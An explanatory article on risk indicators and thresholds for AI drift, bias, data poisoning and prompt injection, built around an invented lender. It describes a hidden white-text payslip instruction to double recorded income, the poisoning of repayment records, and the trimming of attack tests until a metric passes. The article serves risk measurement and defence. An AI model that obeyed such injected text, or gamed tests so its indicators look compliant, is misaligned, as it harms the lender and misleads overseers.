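# Key risk indicators for AI failure modes: drift, bias, data poisoning and prompt injection

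## Risk indicators and the four failure modes

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measured quantity, with a threshold, that signals a change in an organisation's exposure to a particular risk. A bank might track staff turnover because errors and fraud can rise with it, and a security team might count the computers that still lack an urgent software fix. Either number can give managers a reason to investigate, and perhaps to act, before a loss occurs.

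Organisations that rely on machine learning, software whose behaviour comes more from patterns in data than from rules a programmer wrote, face failures that these older indicators largely miss. Four have drawn particular attention. Drift occurs when the conditions a system works in change, or its own behaviour does. Bias occurs when its decisions or errors differ systematically between groups of people. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data the system learns from or looks up. In prompt injection, someone feeds it text that redirects it.

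### Appetite, tolerance and three kinds of indicator

Much of the vocabulary comes from two reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in December 2025, IR 8286 Rev. 1 and IR 8286C Rev. 1. Both are cybersecurity reports meant to connect security teams' work to how senior managers handle risk in general.

In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) define risk appetite as the types and amount of risk that an organisation will accept, on a broad level, in pursuit of value. An appetite statement is usually too general to check anything against. Risk tolerance is narrower. Their glossary defines it as a readiness to bear the risk that remains after the organisation has responded to it. This definition includes no number, but they also advise leaders to give tolerance statements clear and measurable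 boundaries where they can. In the companion report, *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) treat tolerance as a breakdown of appetite that is always the more specific of the two. In practice, then, risk tolerance is the measurable limit of risk that an organisation accepts for a given activity. Risk capacity is higher than both, as it is the most risk an organisation can endure. Exceeding appetite is rarely catastrophic, but exceeding capacity can put an end to the organisation.

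Quinn, Chua and colleagues want key risk indicators (KRIs) to warn when a risk is nearing the limits of tolerance, but their glossary doesn't define the term. *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guidance paper from the Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body for operational risk managers, describes a risk indicator as a metric that gives information on the level of exposure to a given risk at a particular time. It requires an explicit relationship between the metric and the risk. Customer complaints, for example, qualify as an indicator of process errors because there is reason to expect the two to rise together. An indicator is "key" if it tracks an especially important risk, tracks a risk especially well, or ideally does both.

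Key risk indicators are easily confused with two related measures. A key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well a process or control is meeting its target; NIST's glossary defines it as "a metric of progress toward intended results". A key control indicator (KCI) is a measured quantity, with a threshold, that shows how well a safeguard works. KCI does not appear in the acronym lists of the two NIST reports, but the Institute of Operational Risk defines it in full and gives examples, such as the number of network access rights that nobody has reviewed within the set period.

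The same number can be any of the three, depending on who uses it. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of a trading firm where dealers make trades, a confirmation team checks the details with the other party, and a settlement team completes the payments. For the confirmation team, the number of unconfirmed trades is a KCI, since it counts the cases their check has not yet covered. For the dealers it is at best a KPI, a measure of the errors they made. For the settlement team it is a KRI, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail when payment is due. NIST uses the terms even more loosely. Quinn, Chua and colleagues give the number of critical business systems with strong authentication as an example of a KRI, but it looks more like a control indicator under the Institute's definitions. An organisation therefore has to state which risk a number measures and who will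 act on it, because neither is clear from the label alone.

The same terms have spread to work on the most capable AI models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) translates a developer's risk tolerance into paired thresholds, so that if a KRI reaches a certain level, a KCI must reach a matching level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly describes KRIs as measurable proxies for levels of risk. A proxy can stay the same while the risk changes. In the paired scheme, the KRI typically measures what a model is capable of, such as its results on tasks that experts have tied to a real-world harm. But a company that uses a model to run part of its business mostly needs to know how the model is currently behaving.

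### NIST's patching example

Quinn, Ivy and colleagues use what they call a notional case about software flaws to show how the pieces fit together. The case is a teaching example and isn't evidence of what works. It rates severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 10 is the worst possible score.

| Element | In the patching example |
|---|---|
| Risk appetite | Protect mission-critical systems from known vulnerabilities |
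| Risk tolerance | Patch critical flaws (CVSS score of 10) on those systems within 14 days of discovery |
| Controls | Periodic vulnerability assessments; the means to deploy patches |
| KPI | Percentage of critical vulnerabilities patched |
| Leading KRI | Number of mission-critical systems with a critical flaw still unpatched after 10 days |
| Lagging KRI | Number of mission-critical systems with a critical flaw still unpatched after 15 days |

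Suppose a scan finds a critical flaw on a payroll server. For ten days the server appears in neither KRI. If nobody has patched it by then, it enters the leading count, and the organisation has four days left to patch it before exceeding its own limit. If it is still unpatched on day 15, it enters the lagging count. Even one server in that count is a breach, because the tolerance applies to every mission-critical system.

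The KPI is useful for tracking how much of the patching is done, but it cannot show whether the tolerance has been breached, because the tolerance is based on time. Suppose a hypothetical company has patched 98 of its 100 critical vulnerabilities. The KPI is 98% whether the other two were discovered yesterday or three weeks ago. The lagging KRI is zero if they are a day old, and two if they are three weeks old and on different mission-critical systems.

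Reporting also differs between the two thresholds. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues suggest that a risk past its leading KRI can wait for the normal periodic report, while one past its lagging KRI needs a message between reports to tell the people concerned that the organisation has exceeded its tolerance. They give the example of listed companies that must update their risk disclosures every quarter. On that cycle, the four-day margin will often have run out long before anyone senior reads about it. The leading count is therefore mostly useful to the team that installs the patches, while the board sees the trend in how many systems are running late from one quarter to the next.

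Both counts are exposure indicators, which measure how much opportunity a failure has to occur, whether or not it has occurred. (NIST's glossary uses "exposure" differently, for the combination of a risk's likelihood and impact.) Even the lagging KRI does not count attacks. A server can go unpatched for a month without harm, or an intruder can break in on day two, well within the tolerance. An outcome indicator is a count or rate of confirmed failures. In this example, it would be the number of break-ins that investigators had traced to such a flaw.

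### Two senses of "leading"

In the patching example, both KRIs measure the age of an unpatched flaw. The leading one is "leading" only because its threshold is set a few days below the tolerance.

Quinn, Chua and colleagues use "leading" differently, to describe a separate event that tends to come before the harm. They imagine a federal agency that wants only authorised people in its systems and keeps an audit log of successful and failed logins. The log can help establish that a breach happened, but only after the fact. They propose adding a leading metric, such as a rise in external reconnaissance scanning (outsiders probing a network for weak points), which might mean an attack is coming. Their other candidates include surges in network traffic and departures from users' normal behaviour.

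Here, an *early threshold* means a line drawn inside the tolerance, and a *precursor* means an event that comes before the harm. Using an early threshold doesn't require a theory about how attackers behave. If the tolerance for patching is 14 days, a server still unpatched on day 10 will exceed it unless somebody patches it in time. But the threshold only warns that a limit will be broken, so an accurate warning can be useless if the limit was set badly. A precursor's usefulness depends on how closely it is linked to the harm. Scanning may rise without an attack following, and a careful attacker may not scan at all.

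The Institute of Operational Risk cautions in its guidance that truly leading indicators are rare and usually relate to the causes of risk in an organisation's people, processes, technology or market. Extending a trend line does not produce a leading indicator, because the line only shows where exposure could be heading if everything else stays the same. Even a new figure describes the past, because data takes time to collect. These cautions come from financial services in 2010, but they apply to machine learning with little adjustment, and the delay in collecting data can be much longer there.

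### An invented lender

A lender that uses two AI systems can serve as a running example. The lender and all its figures are invented.

The first system is a model, which is software that calculates an output from inputs using settings learned from examples, called training data. Here, the training data consists of 200,000 past loans, each recording the applicant's income, debts and employment and whether the borrower repaid. For each new application, the model produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of default. The lender approves applications that score below 0.10. In an ordinary month, it receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000. The numbers of loans, applications and approvals are invented.

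Judging a score requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer to compare it with. For this lender, the ground truth is whether the borrower defaulted within twelve months of taking the loan, so the lender waits a year for a full answer on each loan. It never gets an answer for the 4,000 applications it turns down in the invented month, because those applicants have no loan to default on. In NIST's patching example, by contrast, a calendar is enough to check whether day 14 has passed.

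The second system is built around a language model, which is trained on a large body of text and produces text in response to text. The lender rents the model from an outside vendor and uses it as an assistant that reads the payslips, bank statements and letters applicants upload. The assistant extracts details such as income and employer, and searches a store of the lender's policy documents. It is also an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions through other software. It can write to the application record and email an applicant about a missing document. It cannot approve a loan, but the income it records goes directly into the scoring model.

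### The four failure modes

Drift and bias can arise without anyone intending harm, but data poisoning and prompt injection need an adversary who wants the system to fail in a particular way. This matters for measurement because an adversary who learns an indicator's threshold can try to stay under it, which a cause of drift such as a recession cannot do.

Drift is a change, after a system goes into use, in a model's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the model's own behaviour. It can happen without an adversary. The lender might start to advertise to students and receive applications unlike those in its training data. Or applicants might look the same as before while rising interest rates make a given level of debt harder to repay, so that applicants who score 0.08 now default more than 8% of the time. The assistant's behaviour can also change if the vendor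 replaces the underlying language model with a newer version that processes payslips a little differently.

Bias is a systematic difference in a model's decisions or errors between groups of people. It often enters before the system goes live, through the training data or the designers' choice of what to predict. If the lender's staff once turned down most applicants from certain districts, the past loans include few borrowers from there, so the model has little data on who in those districts repays. Bias can also appear later, when the mix of applicants changes and the model is less accurate for the new ones. The assistant can introduce bias too, if it misreads payslips in an unfamiliar format more often and the people who hold them bear the errors. Bias, too, can arise without anyone intending it, and overall accuracy can still look good because a large group's good results outweigh a small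 group's bad ones.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model is trained on or retrieves from. Accidental corruption can do the same damage, but it is a data quality fault. Attackers usually corrupt the data before or during training, including any later retraining. Someone with access to the lender's repayment records might mark defaulted loans from one employer as repaid, so that the next version of the scoring model rates that employer's staff as safe borrowers. The effect can appear months after the attack. A false page planted in the assistant's store of policy documents can take effect sooner, the next time the assistant retrieves it, because no retraining is needed.

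Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It happens while the system is in use, and it is possible because the model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, with no dependable barrier between them. For example, an applicant could use white text on a payslip's white background to add an instruction for any software that reads the file to record double the income. A human reviewer would see an ordinary payslip. The attacker needs no password or access to the training data, only the upload button that every applicant has. The scoring model can work exactly as designed and still score a false income.

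## How to turn a failure mode into an indicator with a threshold

A failure mode such as prompt injection is too broad to measure directly. To turn it into a number that somebody will act on, an organisation has to decide seven things in order: how the harm would happen, how much of it is tolerable, what quantity can stand in for the harm, where the data will come from, what value should trigger a response, who owns the risk, and what the owner does once that value is reached. Each choice limits the next, so a team that starts with the data it already collects can easily end up with a threshold that nobody can connect to a loss.

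### Seven steps from harm to action

A harm scenario is a chain of events that ends in a loss. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends splitting the chain into steps that people can measure or estimate, as engineers do for nuclear plants and aircraft. For the invented lender, one chain starts with the payslip whose hidden text makes the assistant record double the income. The scoring model then calculates a low chance of default, the lender approves the loan, and the borrower fails to repay. Writing out these steps shows where the lender could take measurements. Hostile documents arrive every month, but the missed repayments may take a year to show up.

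The next step is to set the tolerance. The framework recommends expressing it as probability times severity over a stated period or, if nobody can quantify the severity, as a scenario with a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, and the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The lender's managers have to choose their own. Suppose they will accept an expected one successful prompt injection a year (an invented figure), where success means that the assistant records a false income because of an instruction in a document.

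A limit of one expected success a year applies to the average, so a single year can have more. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a lender exactly at that limit has a 63% chance of at least one success in a year and a 26% chance of two or more. Managers who meant "at most a 10% chance of any success in a year" would need to reduce the expected number to about 0.1. They should decide which limit they mean before anyone calculates a threshold.

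The third step is to choose a proxy for the risk. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) list five properties of a good metric in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*. It should give the same value when the system has not changed, measure what it is meant to measure, differ between two models only when their risk differs meaningfully, work across different types of model, and improve when the model improves. Getting the same value each time is hard with a language model, which can respond differently to the same document on different runs. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest repeating such measurements and reporting their average and spread. Measuring the intended risk is usually the hardest. The lender could easily count documents with formatting errors, for example, but most of those will be bad scans.

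The data source can undermine a good proxy. To count hostile documents, the lender might use the log of a filter that looks for hidden text, but the log contains only what the filter catches. If the filter misses half of them, 60 logged attempts a year means 120 real ones. Worse, the count goes down when attackers get better at hiding their text. Reviewers could read a random sample instead, but hostile documents are rare. If 1 document in 1,000 is hostile, a sample of 1,000 contains one on average and none at all about 37% of the time. The lender probably needs the log for a quick count and a large sample, built up over many months, to estimate how much the filter misses. (These figures are invented too.)

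A threshold should leave enough time to act. Quinn and colleagues give a teaching example in which an organisation tolerates five failed logins per user per hour, with an early warning at four and a breach at six. Software that guesses passwords can get from four to six in seconds, so the warning is only useful if the response is automatic. In another of their examples, which combines two limits, a company accepts website outages of up to two hours for no more than 5% of its customers. A warning is triggered when an outage lasts 1.5 hours and affects more than 5% of customers, or when it lasts over two hours but affects fewer than 5%. An outage that exceeds both limits is a breach. The lender could likewise set one limit on how many documents contain an income error and another on how large the errors are, so that many trivial misreadings would produce a warning but not a breach.

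The last two steps are to name an owner and agree on an action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests keeping a register that lists, for each risk, the owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the indicators, and an action plan with deadlines and resources. It makes a senior manager the owner and has other people advise and audit. The owner needs the authority to act, so the lender might choose its head of lending operations and authorize that person to stop the assistant from writing incomes into application records.

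### Exposure, control and outcome indicators

The lender can measure the same chain of harm at three points, with an exposure indicator, a control indicator and an outcome indicator. The table gives possible examples for each failure mode.

| Failure | Exposure indicator | Control indicator | Outcome indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Share of applicants unlike those in the training data | Days since staff last compared scores with repayments | Defaults above the number the scores predicted |
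| Bias | Share of applicants from groups with few past loans | Share of refusals that a second person reviews | Confirmed cases of unequal treatment |
| Data poisoning | Number of people who can edit repayment records | Share of edits that staff check against the original | Confirmed corrupted records in the training data |
| Prompt injection | Hostile documents received per month | Share of test attacks that succeed | False incomes that staff trace to an instruction |

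An outcome indicator of zero is hard to interpret without the exposure and control indicators. The lender may have found no false incomes because nobody tried, because the assistant ignored every attempt, or because nobody checked. A high exposure count rules out the first explanation, and the control indicator supports the second if few test attacks succeed. To assess the third, the lender needs to know how many records staff examined.

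Changes outside an organisation can also increase its exposure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends tracking external signals, such as criminals' growing use of language models, alongside measurements of the model itself. The lender might track the number of hidden-text attacks that other lenders report. This is a weak measure of what its own applicants are doing, but it could rise months before they start trying such attacks.

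### How tolerance, exposure and control fix one another

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* links three quantities: the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold. Once an organisation has set any two, the third follows. The lender can work this out by multiplication, because the number of successes it should expect in a year is the number of attempts times the share that succeed:

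attempts per year × success rate ≤ tolerated successes per year

Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 documents a month and 1 in 1,000 carries hostile instructions. That makes 10 attempts a month, or 120 a year. With a tolerance of one expected success a year, the success rate can be at most 1/120, or 0.83%. If attempts triple to 360 a year, the limit falls to 1/360, or 0.28%. An assistant that lets through 0.5% of attacks is within tolerance in the first case and well outside it in the second, although nothing about the assistant has changed. (All of these figures are invented.)

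The lender can also calculate the threshold from the success rate. If the lowest rate it can achieve is 0.5%, its tolerance allows 200 attempts a year, or about 17 a month, so the KRI threshold has to be 17 or lower. According to the framework, AI developers often have to work this way, because there are few effective safeguards against the most serious risks and developers can mostly only vary how capable they let their models become. Under the framework, a developer that can't reach the required control level should pause development. The equivalent for the lender would be to have people read the documents until the success rate or the number of attempts fell.

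The tolerance may also have to cover several routes to harm. The framework describes it as a budget that a developer divides between capabilities. If the lender reserved half of its tolerance of one expected successful attack for attacks that make the assistant send improper emails, half would remain for false incomes, and the limit at 120 attempts would fall to 0.42%.

For the most capable models, the link between the indicators and the harm is much less certain. The framework's example, labeled fictional, uses Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for testing AI models. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Experts would have to estimate how test results relate to harm. The framework suggests asking them which tasks a model would need to master before a crime group's chance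 of getting malware into a large company rose by 10 percentage points. According to a footnote, such links are still difficult to establish. The lender's arithmetic is simpler, but it also depends on the assumption that real attackers succeed about as often as the test attacks do.

Drift needs a different calculation because there are no attempts to count and the damage builds up over time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recession raises the default rate by one percentage point among the 6,000 loans the lender approves each month. Each month of lending then leads to 60 extra defaults. If the lender tolerates 120, it has two months to notice the change and correct the model. This time limit is the control threshold. A full count of defaults takes a year, so the lender can only meet the limit with an indicator that changes long before repayments do.

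### Reading an indicator that has moved

An indicator that crosses its threshold does not show why it did so. Quinn and colleagues advise risk practitioners to check, when a KRI changes, whether a known risk has become more likely, its consequences have become more severe, a new risk has appeared, or controls are failing.

Suppose the lender compares each approved applicant's recorded income with a figure from a credit bureau and adds up the overstatements. In one month the total goes from $200,000 to $800,000 (invented figures). The lender can split this total into the number of errors and their average size. Errors have probably become more likely if the number has quadrupled, and more severe if the average size has. An indicator that only counted errors would miss the change in severity.

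The remaining two causes take more work to identify. One is a new risk. For example, the vendor may have released a new version of the language model that misreads fortnightly pay as weekly pay. Staff can identify this by reading the payslips and finding no hidden instructions. The other is a failing control, such as an update that switched off the filter for hidden text. The lender can check for this by repeating the previous month's test attacks and seeing whether more of them succeed. Two causes can also occur together. If the filter stops working, applicants may make more attempts once they discover that the trick works.

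The right response depends on the cause. A broken filter needs repair, while a rise in attempts may call for a stricter limit on the success rate, even if every control works as well as before. Quinn and colleagues write that an organisation can also change the indicator, or measure it more often if the risk changes faster than the organisation checks it. They warn that more data is not always better, because many organisations already have plenty of operational data but lack a consistent way to interpret it for their leaders.

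### Rival approaches

The seven steps produce a separate indicator for each harm. Other researchers have proposed starting from a model's general statistical properties, an estimate of financial loss, or a composite score.

*Artificial Intelligence risk measurement* (Giudici, Centurelli and Turchetta, 2024) proposes what it calls the first framework of Key AI Risk Indicators, with financial services as the reference industry. It turns the requirements of the EU's then-proposed AI Act into four principles (sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability) and attaches statistical metrics to each. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Babaei and Giudici, 2025) takes a similar approach, with security in place of sustainability, and bases all its metrics on R², a standard measure of how well a model predicts a quantity. R² is one minus the ratio of the model's total squared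 error to the total squared error from always guessing the average, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

Babaei and Giudici measure security as robustness, by comparing a model's predictions on original and altered inputs. To test a model that predicts bank employees' salary growth, they swapped the top 5% of the observations with the bottom 5%. The R² version of robustness was 0.04, while an earlier metric based on rankings gave 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, this model would pass or fail depending on the formula, so a bank can't carry a threshold over from one metric to another.

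Their proposal for turning the scores into risks is also questionable. In a table that maps the metrics onto ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for AI risk management, they treat one minus the score as the likelihood of the risk. Their salary model had an accuracy score (R²) of 0.40, but this doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of causing harm. They suggest setting thresholds with statistical tests such as Diebold–Mariano, which checks whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another. Such a test can show that one model is less accurate than another, but not that the difference is more than the organisation can tolerate.

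Of the four failures, these metrics measure bias most directly. They can show drift if the organisation recalculates them as new data arrives, although measuring accuracy still requires the ground truth. They largely leave out data poisoning, because altering a finished model's inputs is different from corrupting its training data, and a poisoned model can do well on everything except the cases the attacker targets. Babaei and Giudici write that the framework could accommodate prompt injection, but they do not test this in their application.

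*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) estimates losses in money using the FAIR model, an established information security method that breaks a loss down into how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. In its main example, criminals tamper with the data that a selection system retrieves so that the system favours men over women. The paper uses illustrative inputs of 1 to 10 attacks a year, most likely 5, and costs of a few thousand dollars each for lost productivity and for fines. Across 1,000 simulations, the average annual loss is $55,884, with a 10% chance of losing more than $87,879.

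Value at risk usually means a loss that an organisation will exceed only rarely, for example in one year out of 20. Enríquez's figure, $81,589, is the 95th percentile of the simulated results after he removes the lowest and highest tenths. That is only about the 86th percentile of the full set, so roughly one simulated year in seven was worse. A board that took it for a one-in-20 loss would underestimate the risk, because the calculation removes the extreme years that value at risk is supposed to describe.

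An estimate in dollars can still help managers compare an AI risk with other risks, and Quinn and colleagues note that increases in estimated likelihood and financial impact can serve as KRIs. Enríquez's main example combines data poisoning and bias, and he doesn't work through one for drift or prompt injection. Prompt injection would be easy to estimate in dollars, because the lender already has a number of attempts and a success rate and needs only a cost per success. Drift would be harder, because it is a gradual change with no obvious event to count.

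The third alternative is a composite score. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 reports from the public AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and scores each one between 0 and 1. It multiplies ratings of likelihood and impact, each on a scale up to 5, and puts the result through a curve to get 35% of the score. The other 65% comes from ratings of the setting, such as how sensitive the use is, how much oversight applies and how much risk remains after safeguards.

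Unlike the other two, CORTEX covers all four failures. For a general-purpose assistant open to the public, discriminatory outcomes score 0.770 and prompt injection and training data poisoning each score 0.756, all in the "high" tier. Deployment drift scores 0.617, in the "moderate" tier. The likelihood ratings are based on how often each type of incident appears in the database, which had 13 incidents for drift, 42 for prompt injection and 57 for discriminatory outcomes. Drift may rank low partly because a model that slowly gets worse seldom makes the news. The likelihood rating also wouldn't change if hostile documents tripled at the lender.

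The formula also compresses the scores. For the general-purpose assistant, a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438 because of the ratings of the setting, and the worst possible combination of likelihood and impact scores only 0.770. No vulnerability of that assistant can therefore reach the "critical" tier, which starts at 0.85, or drop to "minimal", which is below 0.30. Muhammad and colleagues also give higher oversight ratings to organisations with mature, audited processes, and a higher rating raises the risk score. A company could therefore look riskier after improving its governance, whereas Piorkowski and colleagues ask that a metric improve along with the thing it measures. CORTEX is better suited to an initial ranking of what to investigate than to an alarm.

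### Thresholds in company frameworks and regulation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria to score twelve safety frameworks published by developers of the most capable models. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. KRIs and KCIs fall under risk analysis and evaluation, one of the four parts of the assessment, where the median is 17%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion in that part would still score only 39%, the lowest such ceiling of the four. Every company scores below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so no threshold can be derived from them.

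These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. The benchmark also isn't neutral, because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, based the criteria on its own paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, and three people helped write both. A low score therefore partly shows how far a company is from SaferAI's idea of good practice. The finding on tolerance is less open to this criticism, because anyone can check whether a document contains a measurable limit.

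Public rules generally specify a process more than a number. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is not binding, has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Muhammad and colleagues point out that it sets no formal method for quantifying risk, and Piorkowski and colleagues add that NIST does not intend it as a checklist for certifying compliance. The lender could follow all four functions and still have to decide for itself how many false incomes are too many.

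Bank supervisors have required more, though mostly about who does the checking. In 2022, Piorkowski and colleagues described the US guidance known as SR 11-7 as requiring an independent group within a bank to assess the risks of its models, along with periodic external assessments. They wrote that AI regulations at the time had not specified target values for their measures, whereas US energy law sets the maximum number of kilowatt-hours a refrigerator may use in a year. New York City's law on automated hiring, for example, requires independent auditors to test for unequal effects on different groups and requires the results to be public, but it sets no threshold for compliance.

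A threshold that a company sets for itself can become legally binding. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and can face penalties of up to $1 million each time they violate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A precise threshold would make a violation easier to prove, which gives companies some reason to keep their wording vague.

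### When people are judged by the indicator

A common objection to such indicators is that a proxy stops tracking the risk once people's pay or reputation depends on it. This effect is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. The people who can reduce the risk can usually also change how they measure it, and changing the measurement is often easier.

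The lender could run into this without anyone lying. Suppose its assistant fails 20 of 1,000 test attacks, a success rate for the attacker of 2%, when the limit is 0.83%. Fifteen of the 20 come from a set of 100 attacks that use scanned images. Someone argues that such scans are unrealistic and removes the set. The assistant now fails 5 of 900 attacks, or 0.56%, and the indicator is back within its limit. Applicants can still upload scanned images, and the chance that one of them succeeds is what it was before. (The figures are invented.)

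One response is to have the measurement done by people whose work it doesn't judge. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a chief risk officer who does not own the risks, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and outside experts who can run their own tests. It warns that incentives to report good news can filter out bad news at each level of management. In the lender's case, an auditor could decide which attacks belong in the test and record every change. This would probably stop anyone from quietly removing the scans. Engineers could still tune the assistant to the known test attacks, so the auditor would also need to keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly. Such separation is still uncommon among developers of the most capable models. Seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study score 0% on internal audit.

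Another safeguard is to check indicators against each other, since gaming several at once is harder, especially if different teams produce them. If the success rate in tests falls from 2% to 0.56% while the number of confirmed false incomes stays the same, the test probably no longer measures the risk.

Defenders of thresholds can also point out that relying on judgement alone is no more honest, because managers can then relax their standards without leaving a trace. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues for stating a tolerance explicitly so that outsiders can see when a company weakens it. The lender's removal of the scans is visible only because there was already a limit and a recorded set of tests.

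These replies work best when outcomes are frequent and quick to confirm. Income errors are fairly easy to check, so the lender would soon notice a misleading test. Data poisoning is the hardest case, since the lender may never discover a corrupted record and could go years without a confirmed incident to compare its indicators with. It then has to rely much more on the independence of whoever does the measuring.

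## Measuring drift in a model's inputs

The hypothetical lender waits a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, but it knows who applied as soon as the month ends. It can therefore monitor the model's inputs before it knows who will default, by comparing this month's applications with an earlier set and measuring how much they differ.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, which statisticians call covariates, while the relation between those inputs and the correct answer stays the same. A model that predicts loan defaults would undergo covariate shift if the lender began advertising to students, provided that students were as likely to default as earlier applicants with the same income and debt. The model may still become less accurate, because it was trained on few such borrowers. A rise in interest rates is a different kind of drift, because it changes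 how likely a borrower with a given income and debt is to default.

In *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) make this distinction for credit scoring and warn about a further case, in which only the measurement changes. Their example is a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of risk. A new credit provider enters the market and looks up everyone's record for marketing. Everyone now has an extra enquiry, so the model rates people as riskier although nobody's finances have changed. The usual statistics change just as they would with a new kind of customer, so somebody has to look for the cause.

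The lender also needs a suitable reference sample. Its training data consists of 200,000 loans that it granted, while new applications include those it will refuse. A comparison of the two would show a difference on the first day even if applicants never changed. A better reference would be all 10,000 applications from a month shortly after the model went live. (These figures are invented, as are all the lender's figures below.)

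### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) summarises in one number how far a variable's distribution has moved from a reference sample. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the most widely used measure of its kind in credit risk modelling and traces it to a 1994 book by Lewis.

To calculate it, the lender first sorts records into bins. For example, it might divide the reference month's scores into five bands of 2,000 applications each, from the lowest predicted chance of default to the highest. It then uses the same boundaries to count how many of a later month's applications fall into each band. As long as nobody changes the model, a score depends only on the inputs, so any shift between bands comes from the inputs.

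Let p be a band's share in the reference month and q its share now. The logarithm ln(q/p) is positive if the band has grown, negative if it has shrunk and zero if it has stayed the same. Its average, weighted by the current shares, is Σ q ln(q/p), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how surprising the new data would be to someone who expected the old shares. Swapping the two samples gives Σ p ln(p/q), which is usually a slightly different number. Adding the two gives a result that doesn't depend on which sample comes first. Since ln(p/q) equals −ln(q/p), the sum simplifies:

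PSI = Σ q ln(q/p) − Σ p ln(q/p) = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) uses the same algebra to show that the PSI is the Jeffreys divergence, which statisticians already knew. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term is negative and growth in one band can't cancel out shrinkage in another.

Here is the calculation for a month in which the lender's applicants have moved towards the riskier bands (invented shares):

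| Band | Reference share p | Current share q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.0019 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.0296 |

The PSI is about 0.030, and most of it comes from the two outer bands. For small changes, the PSI is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so if every band had moved half as far, it would be about 0.007.

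### Why 0.10 and 0.25 mislead

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter and colleagues explain that these cut-offs also come from Lewis, who did not tie them to a particular size of shift or allow for chance. Sudjianto and Burakov cite a stricter version with cut-offs of 0.02 and 0.10. The lender's PSI of 0.030 needs no action under the first rule but counts as moderate drift under the second.

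Neither version adjusts for the number of records. Two samples from an unchanged population rarely match exactly, and small samples usually differ more than large ones. To judge a PSI, the lender needs to know how large it would be from chance alone.

The answer comes from a simplification. When q is close to p, ln(q/p) is approximately (q − p)/p, so the PSI is approximately Σ (q − p)²/p. In the example this gives 0.029. It is a sum of squared deviations, and once multiplied by a factor for sample size, a sum of this kind follows a well-known pattern called the chi-squared distribution. The exact shape depends on how many of the deviations can vary freely, a number called the degrees of freedom. There is one fewer than there are bins, because the shares must add up to 100% and the last one follows from the others. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production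 AI Systems*, gives the rule for a reference sample of n records and a current sample of m. If nothing has changed and both samples are large,

nm/(n + m) × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (number of bins − 1) degrees of freedom.

Five bins give four degrees of freedom, so chance produces a value above 9.49 only 5% of the time. If the lender has 10,000 records in each sample, the factor is 5,000 and the result is 148. The applicants have almost certainly changed. If it has only 200 records in each sample, the factor is 100 and the result is 2.96, which chance exceeds about 57% of the time. The lender's PSI of 0.030 is then slightly below 0.04, the average for two samples of that size from an unchanged population.

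The upper cut-off of 0.25 also fails when samples are small. For ten bins and 100 records in each sample, Ba gives a 5% limit of 0.338. Under the chi-squared approximation, chance alone produces a value above 0.25 about 19% of the time and above 0.10 about 83% of the time. A small lender that followed the custom would therefore investigate in most months even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 records in each sample, the 5% limit drops to 0.034, and a real change can stay far below 0.10.

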